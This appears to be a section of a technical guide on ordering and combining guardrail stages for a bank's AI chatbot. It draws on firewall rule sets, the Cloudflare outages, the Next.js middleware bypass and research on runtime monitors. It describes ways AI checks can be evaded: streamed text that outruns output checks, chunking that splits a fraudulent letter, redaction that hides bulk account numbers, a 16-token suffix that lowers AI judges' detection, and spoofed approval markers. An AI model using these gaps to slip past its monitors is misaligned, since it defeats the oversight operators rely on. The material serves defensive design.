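The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is an open-source set of rules for web application firewalls, which inspect the requests that reach a website. Older versions blocked at the first match by default. Since version 3.0, each matching rule has added points to a running total, and the firewall decides after all the request rules, or all the response rules, have run. CRS's *Self-Contained Mode* says that blocking at the first match is faster and easier to understand, but that the log shows only the first threat and several minor warnings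 can never add up to a block.

According to CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, a critical match adds 5 points, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2, and by default the firewall blocks a request when its total reaches 5. One critical match is therefore enough to block a request, as it is under "any block wins", so adding up points only changes the outcome for lesser matches.

Adding scores from separate rules can change the outcome by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a customer pastes a long web link into a bank's contact form. One rule gives the link's many percent signs 3 points as a warning, and another gives the same percent signs 2 points as a notice. Neither rule would block the customer alone, but the combined 5 points are enough to do so.

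Adding points makes sense when each match is separate evidence. For two matches A and B, with H for harmful and L for legitimate requests, the evidence from both is

$$\log\frac{P(A,B\mid H)}{P(A,B\mid L)} = \log\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid L)} + \log\frac{P(B\mid A,H)}{P(B\mid A,L)}$$

The last term is what B should add once A has matched. If B matches whenever A does, both probabilities in that term are 1 and its logarithm is 0, so B should add nothing, but it adds 2. An operator can avoid this by grouping rules that match on the same feature and counting only the highest score in each group, which would leave the customer's score at 3.

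Raising the threshold to 6 would also let the customer through, along with any attack that matches only one critical rule. CRS advises against higher thresholds except temporarily during tuning. More than 50 of its rules cover SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a form, so a real attempt easily scores 15 or 20, while a rare attack that only one rule covers scores 5. The total therefore depends partly on how many rules cover a type of attack. A guardrail stack with six fraud checks and one check for leaked passwords would have the same bias.

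### Exclusions and where they load

CRS recommends fixing this with an exclusion, which switches off a rule or stops it from inspecting a particular field. CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* explains that an exclusion's place in the configuration depends on its type. A start-up exclusion deletes a rule from the loaded set, so it must come after the rules are loaded. A runtime exclusion changes a rule for particular requests, so it must come before the rules. If the bank puts a runtime exclusion for the percent-sign notice after the rules, the 2 points are already in the total when it takes effect, and the firewall still refuses the customer even though the configuration contains the exclusion.

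Near misses help to find such cases early. By default, CRS version 4 reports every request that scores above zero, including those it lets through (CRS, 2026). Harmless requests that regularly score 3 or 4 would be refused if they matched one more low-scoring rule.

A later part of the guide (CRS, 2026) recommends narrow exclusions. If the text editor on one page sets off a rule against malicious scripts, the operator should exclude that field on that page and keep the rule everywhere else. The guide also warns against loading the old and new versions of the rules unchanged into one firewall engine to compare them, because their rule numbers and score variables collide. An add-on renames these so that the old version can keep blocking while the new one only records its verdicts.

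### When stopping early changes the outcome

Stopping early preserves the outcome only if no later verdict could change it. Under "any block wins", processing can stop after the first block, but every check must finish before the final verdict can be an allow. The reverse is true for "any allow wins". A majority vote among five checks that always vote is settled once three agree. A sum of points is settled when it reaches the threshold, unless a later stage can subtract points, for example as credit for a long-standing customer.

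The bank's shortcut for stock questions ends the sequence as soon as a guardrail returns an allow, so those messages follow "first applicable" instead of "any block wins", regardless of what the documentation calls the rule.

The system also needs to define how much a block stops. In the library that OpenAI's *Quickstart* documents, the default is that blocking a tool call leaves the agent running so that it can explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting stops the run. An operator who assumes that every block stops the run may be surprised when the agent tries something else.

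### What an early exit leaves undone

Stopping at the first block can skip work the operator expected on every request, even when it doesn't change the verdict. XACML calls such work an obligation, such as logging the access. A rule that never runs returns no obligation, and the basic deny-overrides algorithm may process rules in any order, so the same denied request can be logged one day and not the next. OASIS recommends the fixed-order version where that matters.

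| Skipped work | Consequence | How it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | After an early block, the log stores the raw account number. After an early allow, the model receives it | Planted test numbers turn up in logs or prompts |
| Logging | Matches by later checks go unrecorded | Fixing one false alarm reveals another on the same request |
| Session counters | Repeated refused attempts never reach a limit | Sessions with many blocks have a counter at zero |
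| Output checks | An unchecked reply reaches the customer | The log has more replies than output verdicts |

The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) documentation describes how blocking a request early can keep later false alarms out of the logs. With CRS's optional early blocking, the firewall can block a request after checking its headers, before it inspects the body. This saves work on large requests. But if a false alarm in the headers blocks a request, any false alarms in the body can appear only after the operator adds an exclusion for the first one.

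Waiting until all the rules have run before making a decision also has a weakness. CRS describes a request whose headers already score above the threshold, but which the web server redirects before the firewall decides. The redirect happens outside the rule set, so a review of the rules alone would not find it.

NVIDIA's guardrails library has a variable that switches off output checks for the next reply. If the bank's developers used it for prepared answers and then let the model add a sentence to them, that sentence would go out unchecked.

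Running every check to get fuller logs can expose private data. CRS gives the example of a user whose password resembles a system command, so each login sets off a false alarm that writes the password into the error log in plain text. The bank should therefore redact sensitive data inside the logging code. It should also update its counters in code that every exit path runs. Each stage should record "skipped" as a separate result from "allow", so that its number of results matches the number of requests.

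### Checks in sequence and in parallel

Three checks of 100 milliseconds each take 300 milliseconds in sequence and 100 in parallel. If one takes 300 and the other two take 10 each, running them in parallel saves only 20 of 320 milliseconds, because a legitimate request must wait for the slowest check. Running checks in parallel also removes the savings from short-circuiting, since every check starts on every request. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends parallel execution for checks that mostly wait for an outside service, and sequential execution for checks that need a lot of local processing.

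Under "any block wins", parallel checks give the same outcome as sequential ones if they receive the same text and the stack waits for every verdict before allowing it. Under the first-applicable rule, the stack has to collect the verdicts and apply them in their listed order. If it uses the first verdict to arrive instead, the outcome depends on which server responds fastest.

Some stacks also run checks alongside the model. OpenAI's library has a "preflight" stage that finishes before the model call and an "input" stage that runs alongside it. A 300-millisecond check that runs alongside a two-second model call adds no delay. But the model may have done much of its work before the check blocks the request, and an agent may have called a tool. OpenAI advises developers to finish the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

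### Checks that finish after the text has gone out

Many chatbots stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them, so an output check may finish after the user has already read the text. NVIDIA's library collects a streamed reply in chunks of 200 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). By default, it sends each chunk to the user before running the output checks on it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*. If a check blocks the chunk, the stream ends with an error message, but the chunk is already on the screen. A setting makes the library run the checks first, but the user then waits longer for the first words.

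Checking a reply in chunks can also miss a violation that a check of the whole reply would catch. Each check receives the new 200 tokens plus the last 50 of the previous chunk, so if a fraudulent letter gives its pretext at the start and its demand 600 tokens later, no single check receives both. The overlap could also cause double-blocking if the bank added up scores across chunks, because a harmless phrase in those 50 tokens would be counted twice.

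Other products make different compromises:

- OpenAI's library waits for all checks by default. If a developer turns streaming on, OpenAI warns, prohibited text may appear briefly before a guardrail reacts.
- Portkey, which runs a gateway between applications and models, treats output verdicts on streamed replies as information only. The application has to act on them, and it receives them in the stream only if the developer changes a default setting.
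- The proxy that Cisco AI Defense documents uses only text patterns in mid-stream and makes no calls to a judge model.

Turning on streaming can change a stage's verdict from a block to an alert, or replace a judge model with a pattern filter, even when the list of guardrails stays the same. An operator who tested the stack without streaming has to test it again with it on.

### The Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025

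Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other organisations' websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 because staff had disabled a rule and the code that ran after it still expected its result. Part of the network returned errors for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

To protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare needed its firewall to read more of each request. Engineers began raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, using a system that introduces changes gradually. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules did not support the larger size. The tool had no effect on customer traffic, so the engineers turned it off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

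The test rules were in a separate set, which the firewall ran through a rule in the main set with the action "execute". Engineers disabled that rule with a killswitch that they had used several times before, but never on a rule of this type. The killswitch worked, and the firewall skipped the test rules. But because the rule's action was "execute", the code that gathers the results then tried to store the second set's results in an object that exists only if the rule has run. The object was missing, so the program failed and visitors received an error page.

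The faulty code had gone unnoticed for years. It affected only customers who used both Cloudflare's managed rule set and an older version of its proxy. The newer version, written in a language with stricter type checks, did not have the error.

A guardrail stack can fail in the same way. If the bank turns off its input classifier for maintenance, the code that combines verdicts may still look for a score. That code has to handle a stage that did not run, and the bank has to test this for each type of stage, since Cloudflare's error appeared the first time staff used the killswitch on an "execute" rule. Alert-only stages need the same test, because disabling rules that could not block anyone stopped all traffic for the affected websites.

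Nobody at Cloudflare had decided that this error should block requests. The company said it would replace such hard failures in critical components. If a configuration file was corrupt, the system would log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it, and some services would probably let customers choose. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages.

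### Fail-open or fail-closed, stage by stage

Cloudflare's plan suits a business whose customers lose their websites when a filter breaks. A stage that keeps account numbers away from a model needs a different choice. For each stage, let h be the share of harmful requests among those on which it fails, and u the share of these that no other working stage would stop. If a harmful answer costs $C_h$ and a false refusal costs $C_r$, failing open is cheaper when

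$$h\,u\,C_h < (1-h)\,C_r$$

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, the other stages would stop half of the harmful ones, and a harmful answer is as bad as 1,500 false refusals. The left side is then 0.75 and the right side 0.999 (in units of one false refusal), so failing open is slightly better. If the same outage disables the other stages, u rises to 1, the left side doubles to 1.5, and failing closed is better. A rule such as "the input classifier may fail open only while the output classifier is running" can account for that change, which a fixed setting for each stage cannot do.

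The share h also depends on the kind of error. In a general outage, the affected requests resemble ordinary traffic. If a classifier fails on one message and works on all the others, the message itself may have caused the failure, and an attacker may have designed it to. An operator can reasonably fail open in a general outage and fail closed when only one message fails.

These would be sensible settings for the bank:

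| Stage | If it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Load the last working list, or block if there is none | A slightly old list still contains most known scam accounts |
| Redactor | Block | The bank cannot take back account numbers once they reach the model or a log |
| Input classifier | Allow in a general outage if the output classifier is running, otherwise block | The model cannot move money, and a later stage still checks the reply |
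| Output classifier | Send a prepared reply with the bank's phone number | No automatic check follows it |
| Human review | Hold the reply and give the customer the phone number | A late decision is not an approval |

The prepared reply makes failing closed much less harmful, because the customer with the stolen card can still reach someone who can freeze it. For human review, OpenAI's agent kit can save a paused run and continue it when the reviewer decides, so the bank doesn't have to choose between allowing and blocking when a reviewer is slow.

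The bank should also check the defaults of the software it uses. If a guardrail in OpenAI's library fails to run, the library by default reports that the guardrail was not triggered and continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", though the usual term in this field is failing open, and offers a "fail-secure" mode that raises an error instead. Its example of a failure is an invalid model name, which, unlike a brief outage, persists until someone corrects it. A typo in a configuration file could therefore disable a guardrail for months while every request appeared to pass it.

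## Placing the stages that rewrite text

After a modify verdict, later stages judge a different text from the one earlier stages judged, and no combining rule can solve this problem. The bank already had one such failure when moving the redactor ahead of the pattern filter let a scam letter through. Operators can freely reorder many other stages, and a short proof shows when they can do so.

### When order makes no difference

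Suppose every stage only reads the request and returns allow or block, no stage keeps state, all of them run, and any block wins. Let $B_i$ be the set of requests that stage $i$ blocks. The stack then blocks a request $x$ exactly when

$$x \in B_1 \cup B_2 \cup \dots \cup B_n$$

A union does not depend on the order of its parts, so neither does the outcome.

If a stage blocks only after two others have raised a warning, the inputs it blocks depend on which stages ran before it. If an allow decision can end the sequence, inputs that the skipped stages would have blocked get through.

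Now add a stage that replaces $x$ with $r(x)$, and a check that blocks the set $B$. If the check runs before the rewrite, it blocks when $x \in B$. If it runs afterwards, it blocks when $r(x) \in B$. The two orders agree on every request only if

$$x \in B \iff r(x) \in B \quad \text{for all } x$$

The rewrite must never change whether the check blocks a request. A redactor that removes account numbers probably meets this condition for a profanity filter, but it cannot for a filter that looks for account numbers. An operator can estimate how often the condition fails by running the check on a sample of requests before and after the rewrite and counting how many results differ.

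Two rewriting stages can also conflict. Suppose the redactor looks for eight digits in a row and another stage removes stray spaces. If the redactor runs first, it misses "3047 1182", and the other stage then joins the digits before they reach the model. Removing the spaces first lets the redactor catch the number.

### Swapping the bank's redactor and classifier

In the bank's stack, the redactor runs before the input classifier. Suppose two messages arrive, again with made-up scores. In one, a fraudster pastes in forty account numbers and requests a friendly letter asking each holder to confirm their details. In the other, an honest customer pastes in a statement with forty payees and asks which payment went out twice.

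| Message | Redactor first | Classifier first |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to forty account holders | 0.45, allow | 0.85, block |
| Statement with forty payees | 0.10, allow | 0.65, escalate |

If the redactor runs first, it replaces all forty account numbers with the same placeholder, so the fraudster's request looks like a letter to one person and passes. If the classifier runs first, the stack blocks the fraudster but sends the honest customer to human review, because long lists of account numbers are common in messages about stolen data. This order also exposes the raw numbers to the classifier, which is a privacy problem if another company hosts it.

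Changing the redactor would help more than moving it. If the redactor labeled the accounts "account 1" through "account 40" instead of repeating one placeholder, the classifier could tell forty accounts from one without receiving any account numbers.

### Approving one version and acting on another

In all these cases, a stage approves one version of a message and a later component acts on a different version. A closely related fault in operating systems is called "time of check to time of use".

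The same problem can occur in the model's reply. Suppose the bank's developers add a step after the output classifier that puts the real account numbers back into the reply. A letter to the customer's landlord passes the classifier with a placeholder in it, and the new step then replaces the placeholder with the customer's account number. The classifier would have escalated the letter if it had contained the number.

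Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, models the fault for agents that use tools. A judge, meaning a classifier or language model that scores a proposed action, receives a text representation of the action, while the software executes the action itself. In this model, an attacker can alter the text by a limited amount without changing the action. Ray added the same 16-token text to 35 harmful instructions. At a threshold of 0.5, the share missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. The results for the other three were compatible with no change. The instructions lacked the context that a deployed judge would have, so the size of the effect may not carry over to deployment.

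Small increases add up over a long task. Suppose an operator has calibrated a judge so that the chance of any harmful action in a task of $H$ steps is at most $\delta$. If altered representations raise the miss rate at each step by at most $\eta$, Ray proves that the chance is at most

$$\min(1,\ \delta + H\eta)$$

With a target of 5%, ten steps and an increase of 2 points per step, the guarantee weakens from 5% to 25%.

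### Email sender authentication

Components can disagree about a message even when each one follows its specification. In *Composition Kills*, Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) studied how email services confirm that a message comes from the address it shows. Three mechanisms share this work, one of which relies on the results of the other two, and the recipient's email program then displays a sender. An email carries several sender identities, and the original design doesn't require them to match, so a server can verify one identity while the email program displays another.

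The researchers tested 10 popular email providers and 19 email clients (nine installed programs and ten web interfaces). They found 18 types of exploit, and every provider and client was vulnerable to some of them. At six of the ten providers, components inside the server were inconsistent with one another. All ten also had faults in which the server and the client identified different senders, or in which a valid signature covered only part of what the recipient read.

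Chen and colleagues trace the disagreements partly to standards vague enough for two careful programmers to read differently. They also blame programs that tolerate malformed messages in different ways, and optional features that only some components support. The study shows that following the specifications isn't enough to prevent exploits, but it doesn't report how many of the 18 involved only compliant components. The sample was small, and the providers may have fixed many of the faults since 2020.

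Their security requirement translates well to guardrails. The server's components must all verify the same sender identity, and the email program must display that identity. For the bank, the input classifier should score the exact text that the model receives, and the output classifier should score the exact reply that the customer gets.

### Five common rewrites

Whether a check belongs before or after a rewrite depends on what the rewrite removes or adds.

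| Rewrite | Check runs before it | Check runs after it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising: giving variant characters and spacings one form | A filter can miss a phrase that the model still understands | The check loses little, except where the variation itself was the warning sign |
| Decoding: turning encoded content into plain text | The check scores the code instead of the content | The check is reliable only if the stack decodes exactly as the component that uses the content does |
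| Redacting | The check has all the evidence, and its logs may too | A rule that needs the removed details never fires |
| Translating | A classifier trained mostly on English may score other languages badly | The translation may drop a threat, and the model may still receive the original |
| Adding a system prompt: the operator's standing instructions to the model | The check never scores the full text that the model receives | The operator's own wording can raise every score |

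The last row can easily cause false refusals. Suppose the bank's system prompt mentions fraud several times, which raises every score by 0.1. The score for the customer with the stolen card rises from 0.55 to 0.65, and the customer has to wait for human review because of words the bank wrote. The bank can avoid this by scoring only the customer's text, since it can test its own fixed text in advance. A protective system prompt can also change how often the model itself refuses, so the bank has to measure that effect separately.

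### One canonical form, or a second check

One remedy is to convert each message into a single canonical form at the start and give that form to every stage and to the model. This prevents mismatches in spelling and encoding, but it also removes detail. A customer who asks whether the bank has spelled her name with the right accent will get a useless answer if the normaliser has stripped the accents. If the model receives the original instead, the stages are checking a different version of the message from the one the model reads.

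The other remedy is to check again after a rewrite. Running a 50-millisecond classifier after each of three rewriting stages adds 150 milliseconds. Running it once, after the last rewrite, adds 50 and still covers the text that the model receives. Repeating a check also gives it another chance to refuse an honest customer, so it makes sense to repeat only the checks that the rewrite can affect.

A stack can also record a fingerprint of the approved text and reject any text that no longer matches it. This check catches every later change, including legitimate ones, which then need some proof of where they came from.

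### How Kubernetes orders its changing and checking stages

Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many machines, is a good design to study because its documentation explains its rules in detail. Requests to create, update or delete an object go through admission control, where operators can add webhooks (outside programs that Kubernetes calls to review the request). Mutating webhooks can change the object, while validating webhooks can only accept or reject it.

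In Kubernetes, every mutating webhook finishes before any validating webhook starts, according to *Admission Webhook Good Practices*. Mutating webhooks run one after another, while validating webhooks, which only read the object, run in parallel.

No single order of the mutating stages works in every case. If one stage sets a download rule for every container in an object and a later stage adds another container, the new container lacks the rule. Kubernetes therefore reruns its built-in mutating stages whenever a webhook changes the object, and its design record *KEP-492* lists this as a fix for the ordering problem. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, an operator can let a webhook rerun too, but by default it never does.

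Running stages again provides only limited guarantees. Kubernetes doesn't guarantee exactly one extra run, and it may reorder the webhooks to reduce the number of extra runs. If the extra run changes the object again, another run isn't guaranteed. One mutating webhook can also overwrite another's change, so only a validating webhook can confirm that the change is still there after all the mutating webhooks have run. A storage conflict or power cut can still keep the approved object from being saved. Other programs may also change the object later, and if one keeps removing a label that a webhook keeps adding, the cycle can continue indefinitely.

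Repeated runs are safe only if a stage leaves its own output alone, a property called idempotence:

$$r(r(x)) = r(x)$$

Under Kubernetes guidance, each mutating webhook should be idempotent, and so should the whole set together. One of the counterexamples in that guidance is a webhook that rejects any object with a certain label and adds that label to all the others, so a second run rejects the objects that the first run labeled. The bank's redactor would have a milder version of this fault if its placeholders contained eight-digit reference numbers, because each run would treat the previous run's placeholders as account numbers.

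Kubernetes also converts objects to a canonical form for each check. Clients can submit the same kind of object through several versions of the interface, and by default Kubernetes converts it to a version that the webhook that runs the check is registered for. But when Kubernetes retired an old version of one object type in release 1.16, webhooks registered only for that version stopped receiving those objects, even though nobody had edited the webhooks.

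Kubernetes recommends letting mutating webhooks fail open and having a validating stage check the final object. The bank's redactor currently blocks every message when it fails. The bank could instead let it fail open and add a simple read-only check after it to block any message that still contains an account number. If that check ran on a different server, a redactor outage would affect only customers who had typed an account number.

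In the admission controller made by SUSE, a software company, an administrator declares whether a policy may change requests. If a policy declared as read-only changes a request anyway, the controller rejects the request. SUSE also advises administrators who are in doubt to use two separate policies instead of one that both changes and checks requests.

Copying the Kubernetes order wholesale would be a mistake for the bank, though. Putting all changes before all checks would place the redactor ahead of the pattern filter and reopen the gap from the introduction. Validating webhooks judge the object that will exist at the end, while guardrails also have to judge what a customer is trying to do, and a rewrite can destroy the evidence. A sensible order for the bank would be:

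1. Normalise the message.
2. Run the pattern filter, keeping account numbers out of its log.
3. Redact, using numbered placeholders.
4. Block the message if an account number remains.
5. Run the input classifier, and give the model the same text plus the fixed system prompt.
6. Put back any account numbers that the reply needs.
7. Run the output classifier on the finished reply.

The output classifier then receives real account numbers, so the bank has to protect its logs as carefully as the filter's.

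### Monitors that halt, edit or delay

Computer scientists have proved that the policies a monitor can enforce on a running program depend on what the monitor may do to the program's actions. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors that watch each step and can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties. These are policies, such as "Send no message after reading a file", where every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterwards. Such monitors cannot enforce "Every customer eventually gets an answer", because however long a customer has waited, the answer may still come.

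Schneider points out that several halting monitors run in tandem enforce all their policies at once. This extends the earlier argument about unions from single requests to whole sequences of actions.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) allows monitors to do more. A suppression automaton can drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add them, and an edit automaton can do both. The paper requires enforcement to be sound, meaning that the output obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that a sequence which already obeys the policy keeps its meaning. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that suppressed everything would count as enforcing any policy.

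Editing lets a monitor enforce policies that are not safety properties. Ray's example is a policy that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both.

Monitors that hold actions back cannot be combined freely. In *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited*, Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues (2021) study enforcers that release the longest opening part of a sequence that satisfies their policy and hold the rest. Suppose one enforcer releases letters only together with their log records, and a second releases actions only in batches of three. If the program produces a letter, a record, a letter and a record, the first enforcer releases all four, but the second passes on only three, so the second letter goes out without its record. A single enforcer for both policies would have waited for six actions.

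Pinisetty and colleagues prove that a series does work if the first enforcer's policy is a safety property, because cutting a sequence short cannot break such a policy. The guarantee does not hold if only the second policy is a safety property. For example, if the second enforcer instead allows at most three actions in total, the letter still goes out without its record. If that limit comes first, the letter-and-record enforcer receives three actions and releases two. Order also doesn't matter when both policies, once satisfied, stay satisfied whatever follows, such as "the customer has proved her identity".

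They prove that one parallel arrangement works for every pair of policies that a finite-state machine can check. Both enforcers receive the original sequence, and nothing new goes out until both would release all of it. The proofs do not cover redactors, because none of these enforcers alters an action, but they show that delays alone are enough to cause interference.

Ray rules out waiting. An agent's tool call may be irreversible, so a guardrail has to decide before the call runs, and it must not hold up legitimate calls. Even if it could evaluate every condition in its policy perfectly, it could enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce the payment policy, because it has to allow the payment before it can know whether a confirmation will come.

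Letting the guardrail substitute a different action does not increase the number of policies it can enforce, but it can make its mistakes less inconvenient for users. If the guardrail wrongly stops 5% of legitimate actions, and each has a safe substitute that inconveniences the user at most a fifth as much as a refusal, the total inconvenience is at most that of refusing 1%. Human review counts as this kind of substitution only if the reviewer always returns a safe action, and Ray does not prove anything about reviewers who make mistakes.

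Conditions such as "contains personal data" depend on judges that make mistakes too. Let judge $i$ miss a share $\beta_i$ of the harmful actions that all $m$ judges are supposed to catch, and wrongly flag a share $\alpha_i$ of legitimate ones. If any flag blocks, then however the errors overlap,

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i \beta_i - m + 1\Big) \le \Pr(\text{all miss}) \le \min_i \beta_i$$

$$\max_i \alpha_i \le \Pr(\text{any false flag}) \le \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i \alpha_i\Big)$$

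Suppose one judge misses 10% of harmful text and wrongly flags 3% of harmless text, while a second misses 20% and wrongly flags 4%. If text is blocked when either judge flags it, the pair will miss at most 10% of harmful text and wrongly block between 4% and 7% of harmless text. These bounds assume that each judge's error rates apply to the text it receives, so if a rewriting stage sits between the judges, the operator has to measure the second judge on rewritten text.

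Agents also complicate the proof that read-only checks can go in any order, because a block can change what the agent does next. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a guardrail. With a strict guardrail, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and five only when it was present. With a lighter one, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guardrail as proof that blocking changes later behaviour, although some may be due to chance if the agent's choices vary from run to run. If each check returns its own error message, swapping two checks can change which message the agent receives, and so its next action. Returning the same message for every block would prevent that.

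## Passing scores, labels and history between stages

Stages also pass on information about a message, such as a risk score or a note that an earlier check has run. One example of this shared state is the running total that counted the stolen-card customer's words twice. Failures in shared state are hard to diagnose because the stage that returns the wrong verdict may be working correctly on a wrong input.

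### Six kinds of shared state

| What stages share | If it is missing | If it is stale | If another stage overwrites it | If an untrusted party supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A reader may treat "no score" as the lowest score | It describes an earlier version of the text | A later, milder score hides a high one | The sender rates its own message harmless |
| Source label | Text from a web page counts as the customer's words | It still reads "customer" after outside text has joined the message | A summary of several sources keeps only one label | A document claims to come from the bank |
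| Permission | A broad default allows everything, a narrow one nothing | A former employee can still approve letters | One task runs with another task's rights | An agent grants itself access |
| Session counter | Every attempt counts as the first | Settled warnings still count against the customer | Two requests at once each write "1", and one attempt disappears | A customer resets the count |
| Cached verdict | The stack repeats the check | An old approval outlives the policy behind it | One customer's verdict replaces another's | An outsider approves a request in advance |
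| Threshold computed from recent traffic | The classifier has no limit to apply | It reflects last month's customers | Two classifiers shift each other's baseline | Anyone who sends enough messages can move it |

Only the missing cached verdict is harmless, since it costs nothing but time.

Session counters exist because a harmful request can be spread over several messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) criticises evaluations that score one turn at a time, and proposes tracking how far a conversation has drifted, what the model has disclosed so far and whether its refusals are softening. A simpler counter adds each message's score $r_t$ to a fading total:

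$$s_t = \lambda s_{t-1} + r_t$$

Suppose the bank halves the old total before adding each new message's score ($\lambda = 0.5$) and refuses at 0.8. A fraudster who spreads a request over messages that score 0.45 each reaches 0.84 on the fourth and is refused. An honest customer whose messages score 0.1 each never exceeds 0.2, but would be refused on the eighth message without fading. The customer with the stolen card scores 0.55, and if she asks a follow-up question about the theft that also scores 0.55, her total reaches 0.825 and the bank refuses her. This is double-blocking by one stage across two messages. Counting each suspicious feature once per session would keep her below the threshold, and the fraudster's total would still grow if every message added a new suspicious feature.

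A cached verdict is safe to reuse only if the cache key contains everything the verdict depended on. Suppose the input classifier reads the whole conversation, but the cache stores its verdicts by the text of the latest message. Once the classifier has approved "Yes, please send it" in one conversation, the stack approves it in all of them. Adding the conversation and the policy version to the key fixes this, but then the key almost never repeats. Caching therefore mostly suits stages that judge a message on its own.

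Thresholds computed from recent traffic cause a less obvious problem, because the traffic that reaches a stage depends on the stages before it. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages an hour and its classifier escalates the highest-scoring 1%, or 100 messages. If a fraud campaign adds 500 harmful messages, the classifier escalates 105, and at least 395 of the harmful ones go through without review. Suppose instead that an engineer improves the pattern filter so that it blocks the 60 worst messages before they reach the classifier. The classifier still escalates 1% of the remaining 9,940, so it now escalates about 59 milder messages that it would have passed before, even though nobody changed the classifier.

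Cloudflare's customers use bot scores to keep automated visitors out, and its *Bot scores* documentation describes an optional engine of this type. The engine learns a baseline from a site's own traffic and immediately gives automated outliers the most bot-like score. Cloudflare advises against using it on sites that expect a lot of traffic from other programs, and is retiring it.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

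Cloudflare had a longer outage seventeen days before the one caused by a disabled rule, and a missing score played a part in it. Cloudflare's bot scores normally run from 1, for a request that is almost certainly automated, to 99, for one that almost certainly comes from a person. Customers write their own rules using these scores, for example to block every request that scores below 30. The model that produces most of the scores needs a file of the features it uses to tell people from programs, and Cloudflare's systems replace that file every few minutes.

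Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions. The query that built the file selected a table's columns without specifying the database, so after the change it also returned columns from a second database. The file usually held about 60 features, but the enlarged one exceeded the 200 that the proxy, the program that carries customers' traffic, could load.

Cloudflare was running two versions of the proxy at the time. The newer one returned error pages. The older one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, which means "not computed" in Cloudflare's documentation. Rules that block low scores also catch zero, so customers with such rules blocked large numbers of real visitors. Customers on the older proxy who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

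The customers' rules worked as written. The fault was to record a missing score as zero, at the dangerous end of the scale used for real scores. On the bank's scale, where high scores mean danger, the same zero would have let every message through. Missing data did weaken Cloudflare's email filter during the same outage. The filter temporarily lost a source of reputation data on IP addresses, which made its spam detection less accurate and stopped some checks on newly registered domains from triggering. Cloudflare found no critical effect on email customers, but a drop in blocked messages is much harder to notice than an error page.

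The shared file also misled the engineers, who first suspected an attack. They were updating the database servers gradually, so every five minutes the query could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. They put an earlier file in place, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the errors began. Logging the data version behind each verdict makes this kind of alternation easier to recognise.

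Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two interfaces where a better default would have spared most customers. The code that read the file should have fallen back on validated defaults, and the proxy should have let traffic pass with an acceptable classification when the bot module failed. Cloudflare calls its finished policy "fail stale" because systems use the last good data first and fail open or closed only as a fallback. Its engineers must now also make each service check that its dependencies are in an expected state.

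If the default score is in the safe range, a later stage cannot distinguish a default 50 from a computed 50. A separate status field avoids this. The bank's classifier could return "no score, file rejected", and every stage that reads the score would then need a rule for that case. Such a rule is necessary even without an outage. Cloudflare's customers, for example, get a score of zero whenever a redirect handles a request before the bot module runs.

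Missing information can also count against a user when a proxy removes it. Browsers normally send a header that identifies them, and Cloudflare gives any request without it a score of 1, which marks the request as automated. Some companies' proxies strip that header from their employees' traffic, so two rules that are each defensible alone combine to misclassify those employees as bots. Cloudflare calls this a common cause of false alarms.

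### The Next.js middleware flaw

Shared state can also come from the wrong person. Next.js, a website framework maintained by the company Vercel, lets developers run code called middleware before a page handles a request. Some sites use it to check that a visitor has logged in. Middleware sometimes fetches another page from the same site, which could start the middleware again in an endless loop. According to Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), Next.js prevented this with an internal marker that the routing process used to recognize that the middleware had already run.

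The routing process accepted the marker from anyone, so a request from outside could use it to skip the middleware. Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025) gives login cookie checks as an example of what such a request could skip. The patched versions validate the marker and remove it if validation fails. Vercel advised site owners who could not upgrade to strip the marker from requests before they reached the server.

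Sites that Vercel hosted were safe because routing there runs in a separate system. Vercel describes this protection as incidental, and an operator who had tested only on Vercel's platform would have missed the flaw in an application that was vulnerable elsewhere. The postmortem also advises against using middleware as the only protection for a page. That advice still matters because NVD's *CVE-2026-44575* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records a separate Next.js flaw that affects sites relying on middleware for authorization.

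After the repair, Next.js validated the marker with a random identifier. According to Vercel's *CVE-2025-30218*, the application attached this identifier to every request its middleware made, including requests to other companies' servers, which had no use for it. Vercel considered exploitation unlikely because an attacker would have to control one of those servers, but it fixed the leak anyway. It was already planning to remove the loop prevention altogether.

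The bank could easily build the same flaw. Suppose the output classifier rejects a reply and the stack retries the request. To save 50 milliseconds, the developers mark the retry "input checked" so that it skips the input classifier. The outermost server then has to delete that marker from everything customers send. The marker also needs to include a fingerprint of the approved text, so that it becomes invalid if the text changes.

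### How context gets lost between controls

Checking which stage wrote a field is not enough when a stage legitimately needs to change it. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice. A policy gateway approves a payment of 5,000 from account 17 to "merchant 9", an alias. An adapter then translates the request into the form the payment system needs, replacing the alias with a real account number.

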